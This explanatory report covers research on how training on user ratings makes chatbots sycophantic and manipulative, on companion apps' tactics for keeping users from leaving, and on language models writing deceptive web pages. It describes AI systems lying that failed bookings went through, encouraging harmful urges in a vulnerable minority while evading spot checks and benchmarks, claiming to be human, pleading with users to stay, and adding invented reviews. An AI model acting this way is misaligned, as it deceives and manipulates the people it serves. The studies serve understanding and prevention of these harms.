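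Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × r) than the correcting ones. With a gentle push, this depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. With a strong push, a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have the higher average reward. The shift is small if the model was already nearly certain to correct the user. If reply A started at 1% in the tenant's case, the strong push would raise it only to 7%.

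A developer can get a similar effect without retraining by having the model draft several replies and sending the one with the highest reward. With five drafts in the tenant's case, at least one is reply A 83% of the time, and A is then always sent. In experiments across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for replies that agreed with the user, and that the difference in reward predicted which way the model's behaviour shifted.

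### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Besides paying raters, companies can train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

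In the therapy setting, users described an urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and even advise them on how to act on the urge. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In the booking setting, users wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to rate the chatbot poorly if it mentioned the error. It learned to tell them the booking had gone through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which raised their later ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out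 the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside the advice setting. The reward covered only one or two exchanges, so a chatbot can evidently learn these tactics without the rewards measured over months that give recommender systems an incentive to change people's tastes.

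Many real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a majority who gave sensible ratings and a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. Background text suggested that the minority were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made up their own minds. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to everyone else. The result held when the text did not describe the minority as gullible.

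Further safety training did little to stop this, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering worked somewhat better. Before training, the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. They tried a general prompt, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale and using the rejected conversations as bad examples, but none was clearly best. Filtering stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead. In the therapy and political settings, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

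The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence of intent.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed the ratings to be exploitable. Their experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but don't measure how often real people give them. The researchers also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. Wen and colleagues used human raters that year and found that training on their ratings can lead models to mislead the raters about factual and coding answers.

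### Why spot checks miss targeted harm

If 2% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98^100). She would have to read 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She can also miss harm in the conversations she reads. The booking chatbot's remark about the weather in New York, for example, is easy to read as friendly advice. If she recognises only half of the harmful conversations she reads, her chance of finding none in 100 rises to 37%.

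A company can use another model to review far more conversations, but false alarms then become a problem. If a judge model checks 10,000 conversations, catches all 200 harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it produces 196 false alarms. Nearly half of the flagged conversations are harmless, and someone still has to separate them from the harmful ones.

Standard benchmarks don't sample real conversations. If no test prompt comes from someone who seems to depend on the chatbot, the test may never reveal behaviour targeted at such users, however many prompts it contains. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Further safety training improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful. The researchers recommend inspecting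 conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

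The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably made the shift worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither explanation quantifies the effect of each change, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the user ratings.

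OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

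The trial with users was unlikely to give much warning, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A model that has become better at earning thumbs-up ratings will earn more of them in a trial, even if its advice has not improved. Reading more conversations might have helped, since the change was noticeable and affected ordinary users.

By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the operator's instructions that users normally don't see. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

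### Training for sales, votes and attention

A company can also train a model directly on whether its writing wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, compared two texts at a time and picked one. El and Zou trained the models on the texts it picked. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the characters thought of each text. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or unsupported claims.

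| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

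These results are for text feedback, and each row follows one model. El and Zou's abstract gives more striking pairs of figures for sales and elections, but those pairs combine a gain from one model or training method with an increase from another.

The false claims were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. They also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media posts. Of all the harms El and Zou measured in the two models, only Llama's disinformation on social media fell.

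Most of the winning texts were accurate. Llama's better sales record came with about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products tested. In a shop with a million product descriptions, the same rate of increase would add about 3,200 misleading ones, possibly without anyone having asked for them.

El and Zou also asked people which product description would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in sales appeal extended beyond simulated customers. The test doesn't show whether the false details helped, since people may just have preferred the livelier writing.

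### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a general preference for flattery in three collections of human choices between replies. They scored each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful reply, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people from five countries.

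In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was reasonable. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred less validation. Developers can therefore teach a model different habits by choosing different raters and instructions.

Many developers also have a language model grade replies in place of a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with graders that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, and with graders that downplayed them. Stressing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to raise it, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

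In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In most cases, the models were about as sycophantic after learning from sample replies, before any preference training, as they were at the end. OLMo 3, for example, scored 53% on a test of flattering advice after its initial training on text, 84% after the sample replies and 88% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

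This is good evidence that developers shouldn't look only at ratings for the cause of flattery. If a model learns flattery from sample replies that its developer chose, it makes little sense to blame users' tastes. However, the three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they learned from prepared pairs of replies, whereas GPT-4o's update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with the mathematics, which shows that preference training amplifies agreement only when the reward favours it. How much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add to flattery in a large commercial model is still unclear.

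### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

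Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight rounds. All participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

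On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic reply felt more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 in their own. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and by 0.49 in their own. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

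People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic AI about 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest". Neither making the tone warmer nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, although they trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when told a person wrote it.

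The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them reconsider. Some participants in the chats about real conflicts may also have been right, in which case apologising less was not a mistake. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had judged those people to be in the wrong, but participants had nothing at stake in a quarrel they only imagined.

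### Sycophancy in 2026 models

More recent models still give way to users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On opinion questions about language technology, it took the user's stated side 71.7% of the time. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%. A system prompt that told it to put accuracy before agreement cut its agreement on the opinion questions to 54.8% and raised its factual accuracy to 81.9%. A prompt that told it to put agreement first lowered accuracy to 8.7%, so operators have a lot of control over how far a chatbot gives in.

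Personalisation can make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Conversations involving a different person also increased it, while long stretches of neutral analysis reduced it slightly. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

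Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys system prompts to state something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic's pre-release checks include testing whether a model misleads users.

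Sycophancy figures from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. The paper also warns that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against people's sense of what is sycophantic.

Researchers have proposed changes at several stages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that it rewards correcting users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement, the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. This penalty would limit the damage from ratings but leave the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in earlier stages. To remove that, developers would also have to check the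 sample replies.

### Whether users want agreeable replies

One could object that a chatbot that agrees with people gives them what they want, and that overriding their ratings is paternalistic. Ratings from one study lend this some support. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini, which was given one of four sets of instructions. Another 198 used it for feedback on emails they had written. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default.

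Participants in Naveed and Fain's study did not rate either of the deliberately flattering versions significantly higher than the default. Adding flattery therefore seems to gain a developer little, at least in conversations like these, while reducing it may lower approval somewhat. The accuracy-first version didn't change people's opinions significantly more often, though it did make them more likely to lose some confidence. The final emails were of similar quality under all four versions. On these tasks, Naveed and Fain found no clear practical benefit from the accuracy-first version to offset its lower ratings.

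Agreement is also often the right response. A chatbot should tell a user who has read her lease correctly that she is right, and someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview isn't asking for an assessment. The objection is much weaker when people want an honest judgment and mistake flattery for one, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. Their approval is weak evidence of what they want because it rests on a false belief about what they are getting. The same is true of a thumbs-up from a user who doesn't know that a booking never went through.

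Ratings also come too early to reflect many consequences. A tenant may rate a chatbot's answer highly because it pleases him, before his landlord asks for two months' rent. Ratings also leave out other people the answer affects. When a user asks about a quarrel, the other person doesn't rate the reply, even though a different one might have led the user to apologize.

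## How companion chatbots keep users from leaving

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or that people use, as a friend, partner or confidant. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI and Chai, and some people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. Replika and Chai each have millions of active users, and about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Sycophancy makes these chatbots pleasant to talk to, and they can also make users feel that they are letting someone down by ending a conversation.

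### How the bond forms

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defines a companion system by its aim of winning one user's affection by building a lasting history with that person. Unlike a chatbot that sells train tickets, a companion needs to remember each user.

A companion chatbot usually runs on an ordinary language model. The company, or a user who creates a character, writes a description of a persona, such as a shy painter who is fond of the user. The app also keeps notes from earlier chats, for instance that the user has an exam on Thursday. The app gives the model the description, the notes and the latest messages, and the model writes a likely continuation. On Thursday evening that might be "How did it go? I've been thinking about you all day." The second sentence is false, since nothing in the app was thinking about the user that day. The app can send the message as a notification,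 so that it arrives like a text from a friend.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, call this kind of pretence "playacting". A companion may discuss what it liked in a film it "watched", or express disappointment when the user wants to leave. The company Kindroid set up social media accounts for its companions, where paying users can post on their companion's behalf.

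Anthropomorphism is the psychological term for attributing human traits, such as feelings or consciousness, to something that isn't human. People do this even when they know the thing isn't human. Luria told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI, but that they respond socially anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle saw this in the 1990s with the Tamagotchi, a toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Companion chatbots combine a similar apparent need for care with fluent conversation. Harvard D3, a Harvard website, points out that because these chatbots appear to need care as well as give it, users can come to feel responsible for them.

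### How companies earn money from the bond

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in many cases, engagement. Sessions on some apps last as long as video game sessions, but many users eventually leave, so companies have a strong incentive to keep them.

Replika rewards people who log in on consecutive days. They can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion, or on changing its personality. A banner also repeatedly prompts them to unlock the paid version. Joshi and colleagues describe a case from a 2024 complaint against the company, in which Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried to open one, it was unavailable, and the chatbot, in its role as the user's partner, replied that maybe they would upgrade to the paid version together someday.

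### A list of 37 patterns

To compile their list, Joshi and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, collected dark patterns from research on websites, games, social media and other technologies, and kept those that could apply to chatbots. They then analysed how each might appear in a conversation, looked for examples in current products, and grouped the results by kind of risk. Some examples came from press reports and others from the researchers' own test conversations.

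| Area | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | 9 | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret, though company staff may read chats |
| Misleading information | 8 | Replika advertised a companion that "truly cares" |
| Engagement at the cost of autonomy | 4 | ChatGPT ended replies with teasers about what it could reveal next |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion made the user feel guilty for leaving |
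| Pressure to pay | 9 | Replika sent blurred pictures that required an upgrade |

Many of the patterns are old ones in a new form. Luria told 404 Media that chatbots offer a follow-up action after each prompt in place of social media's infinite scroll (*New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*).

The list describes patterns that can occur but doesn't measure how often they do. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies time advertisements to users' moments of distress, but included the pattern because chatbots would make it easy. Some of their examples are hard to call deceptive. If a user asks about furniture and the chatbot asks for the room's dimensions, they count that as pressure to disclose personal data, though a human decorator would ask the same thing.

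They accept that people may want many of these features, and that the harm often comes from combining them, as when an app sells things by using a bond the user enjoys. They would rule out playing on users' emotions, targeting users when they are vulnerable, and adding purchases without clear consent.

### Chatbots that claim to be human

Some chatbots not only simulate feelings but also deny being software. Reuters reported in 2025 that a Meta chatbot had repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman, invited him to "her" apartment and given him an address. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries.

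404 Media had earlier found therapist-themed chatbots on Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists and made up credentials. Character.AI lets users type in a celebrity's name and have its software fill in the rest of the profile, though it shows disclaimers that the characters are artificial.

A language model can claim to be human without being instructed to lie. If its persona is a woman who flirts with the user, and he asks whether she is real, "yes" may be the most likely next line in the story. A user who asked for a role-play may want that answer, but the man who set out for the apartment evidently took it as fact. The company can't always tell these users apart, which is a reason to have the chatbot step out of character whenever someone sincerely asks whether it is human.

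These cases show that the false claims happen and can have grave results, but they don't show how common the claims are. Most users seem to know they are talking to a chatbot, so outright claims to be human probably account for a small part of companions' influence.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reports a preliminary study of three apps in which nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and did so more often after longer conversations. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave and gives the app time to respond.

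The researchers tested five popular companion apps and Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing. They held 200 conversations with each app. In each conversation, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two people independently checked the 1,200 replies for manipulation, agreed almost every time, and found six tactics.

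| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% |
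| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The latest full version of the research gives an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Many reports cite 43%, from an earlier version that may also have excluded Chai, since the remaining four apps average 43.4%.

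All of this happened after four exchanges with a new user, so these apps start sending pleas before a long relationship has formed. The test conversations can't show how the same apps reply to someone who has used them every day for a year.

### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments, registering their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant sent a ready-made goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then use a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

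The table shows the average time people stayed and the number of messages they sent after Jessie's reply. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
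| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The effect on the number of messages ranged from 0.43 standard deviations for emotional neglect to 1.31 for fear of missing out. The often-quoted rise of "up to 14 times" refers to fear of missing out and seems to count only the increase, since people sent an average of 3.60 messages after that tactic and 0.23 after the neutral farewell, a ratio of nearly 16. The strongest tactic added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

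Curiosity explained part of the effect of appeals to fear of missing out. Anger explained part of the increase in messages under all five tactics, but it did not make people stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt explained none of the effects, perhaps because people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. This evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work, because it relies on how people described their feelings afterwards.

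The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. One person asked Jessie, "Are you threatening me?", which would count as engagement in an app that measures success by messages sent.

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared messages that appealed to fear of missing out with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The tactic worked equally well after short and long conversations. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged.

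Manipulation can also drive customers away. In the experiment with the fictional app, coercive restraint and emotional neglect made people more likely to say they would quit, warn others and hold the company liable. Pressure to respond made them more likely to say they would quit and warn others, and the premature exit tactic slightly increased how liable they thought the company was. Appeals to fear of missing out, which had kept people longest, had none of these effects.

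In his interview with Karpas, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting such manipulation. However, participants did rate fear of missing out as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A teaser may seem too harmless to quit over. In his 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas wrote that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting once they perceive a manipulative intent.

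These experiments are good evidence that a single sentence from a chatbot can make someone stay longer. But the participants were paid, had no history with the chatbot, and had only one conversation each, so the experiments can't show how a plea affects a lonely person who has confided in the same companion for months. Guilt might affect that person much more, or they may have learned to ignore the pleading.

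### Designed and emergent tactics

When a user tries to leave Cute AI, a companion app, the buttons offer a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". This text is fixed, so a person presumably wrote it, just as people decided that Replika should reward daily logins. Both are familiar deceptive designs, similar to the refusal buttons that shame customers on shopping sites.

A language model generates the replies to a goodbye, so it is harder to tell why some of them plead with the user to stay. The company may have told the model in its system prompt to be clingy or to keep the conversation going. It may have trained the model on long chats, and pleading could have become more common because it kept users talking. Or the model may be imitating fiction, in which lovers seldom accept a goodbye without protest. De Freitas and colleagues do not establish which of these happened, or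 whether the designers knew how common such replies were.

The choice of characters may explain some of the pleading. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters, some of whom may have been written as jealous or possessive, and users who pick such characters may want some drama. That can't be the whole explanation, because Replika pleaded 31% of the time even though the researchers created new profiles of their own there. Flourish never pleaded, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. Flourish is only one app, and its model and personas may also differ from those of the others, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading.

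The best evidence that training can make a chatbot manipulative comes from outside the companion industry. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to manipulate users from ratings alone: their simulated therapist learned to encourage harmful urges. A company that rewarded its model for long sessions could get similar results without intending to, but there is no public evidence that the makers of companion apps trained their models this way.

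Joshi and colleagues list both kinds of tactic because they affect users in the same way. Since the audit appeared in 2025, companies have been able to check how their apps respond to goodbyes by sending a few hundred farewell messages, so a company that keeps the pleading replies can't plausibly call them accidental.

### Loneliness and dependence over weeks and months

Delaying a user's exit by a minute matters more if extra use does harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT. Each combined a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged over 300,000 messages.

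The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper, lists the questionnaires, which rated loneliness from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. In the revised version of the trial, neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, as did those who trusted it more or felt more socially attracted to it.

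This trial doesn't establish that extensive use can increase loneliness, though Joshi and colleagues cite it for that claim. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation but not the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one made people lonelier overall. It also tested ChatGPT, not an app that uses emotional appeals to keep people from leaving.

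In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be helpful or harmful, because the main scale measured only how far each answer was from neutral. The study did not vary how humanlike Replika seemed, so the finding fits its hypothesis that wanting connection increases the impact by making the chatbot seem more humanlike, but can't prove it.

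Other studies have found that companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely. These include the earlier work that led to De Freitas's interest in goodbyes and the study described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. These results need not contradict Guingrich and Graziano's. A friendly chat may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone feels three weeks later, and people who seek out Replika may get more from it than people researchers pay to use it.

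Users can feel less lonely and still become dependent on a companion chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. In long-term research on Replika, many users described friendship and emotional support, while some found it hard to stop using the chatbot.

It is hard to tell from frequent use alone which of these is happening. De Freitas compares companion chatbots to human friends, noting that people keep going back both to good friends and to friends who make them feel guilty for leaving. A company that looks only at return visits can't tell the difference and has little financial reason to try.

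A company's decisions can also hurt people who depend on its companion chatbot. When Replika made its chatbots less romantic in 2023, some attached users had mental health crises, according to 404 Media. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user described the loss as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Joshi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit such attachments by charging people to keep a companion's memories or personality, though they have not found a company that does this.

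## Deceptive interfaces written by language models

Language models also write web pages, and a single page can steer every customer who visits it. A shop owner with no design training can ask a chatbot for a newsletter sign-up box and paste the code into her site, a practice known as vibe coding. If the box has no "no thanks" button, perhaps nobody decided to leave it out.

### Why an ordinary request can return a deceptive page

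A language model tends to write web pages like the ones in its training text, and many of those are manipulative. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found deceptive patterns on at least 11.1% of about 11,000 shopping sites, and more often on the prominent ones. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Alse et al., 2026) points out that a model trained on such pages can reproduce a manipulative design as an ordinary convention. Developers then train these models mainly to write code that runs and passes tests, and a form with a trick question passes those tests. Many of the models never process an image of the finished page, only text, so a nearly invisible "decline" link can go undetected.

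Including a goal such as "increase sales" in the request probably also makes countdown timers, scarcity messages and customer testimonials more likely in the reply, because such phrases are common in marketing advice, which recommends these features. The studies below measured models' output, but none traced this process inside a model.

### Twenty shoe shops built with ChatGPT

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Ten participants made a product catalogue that included the shop's own sneaker, and ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to increase sales of the sneaker or newsletter sign-ups. Participants had to word their requests neutrally, so they could not name buttons or colours, ask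 for anything to be enlarged, or use words like "force". The researchers discarded another 30 sessions in which people broke the rules or handed in unusable work.

Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no deceptive patterns. After the two rounds of changes, every page had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The most common patterns were discounts (18 instances), visually prominent elements (17), testimonials (11) and limited-time messages (11).

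One of the two catalogues with nine patterns started out fairly harmless, with a banner for The Schu that moved up and down to catch the eye. The final version added reviews by customers who didn't exist, warnings of low stock and high demand, a discount and a limited-time message. It also added an invented table that gave an exact price for The Schu but only a price range for its rivals, so shoppers couldn't easily tell which was cheaper. ChatGPT suggested loyalty points as well, "even if imaginary for now". The participant, who had rated himself proficient in deceptive design, was dissatisfied with the page, but his complaints were about broken parts and design choices he disliked.

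ChatGPT often named the tactics in its explanations. In one, it wrote that the page used "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". This is weak evidence that a sales goal steers the model towards marketing advice.

ChatGPT came close to giving a warning in only one of the 20 conversations, where it proposed a pre-ticked newsletter box and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In three others, it hinted that some content was made up, for instance by suggesting that the user replace the reviews with real customer feedback "if available".

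Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and seventeen held the person who wrote the prompts responsible for any harm. When the researchers asked about the morality of the designs, only four participants objected to the fake reviews or the pressure on customers. Another participant called his page fair while mentioning that it contained invented reviews.

The requests were less neutral than the rules suggest. One participant asked for a page that would make people "more tempted to sign up", and all of them had to ask twice for better results. ChatGPT could change only the page, and it had no real customers or stock figures to use. Invented reviews are placeholders in a mock-up but become fraudulent if the owner publishes them. ChatGPT seldom told users to replace them. Participants knew that no one would shop there, which may partly explain their lack of concern.

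Krauß and colleagues gave the prompts from five ChatGPT sessions to two other models. The five final pages contained 30 deceptive patterns when written by ChatGPT, 22 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and five by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini sometimes described changes without making them, so its count is hard to compare with the others. Claude gave one explicit warning about legal and ethical problems. Colin Gray, whose ontology of dark patterns the researchers used, told Fast Company Middle East that the study provided some of the first evidence that tools like ChatGPT can introduce deceptive patterns.

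### An audit of 1,080 shop components

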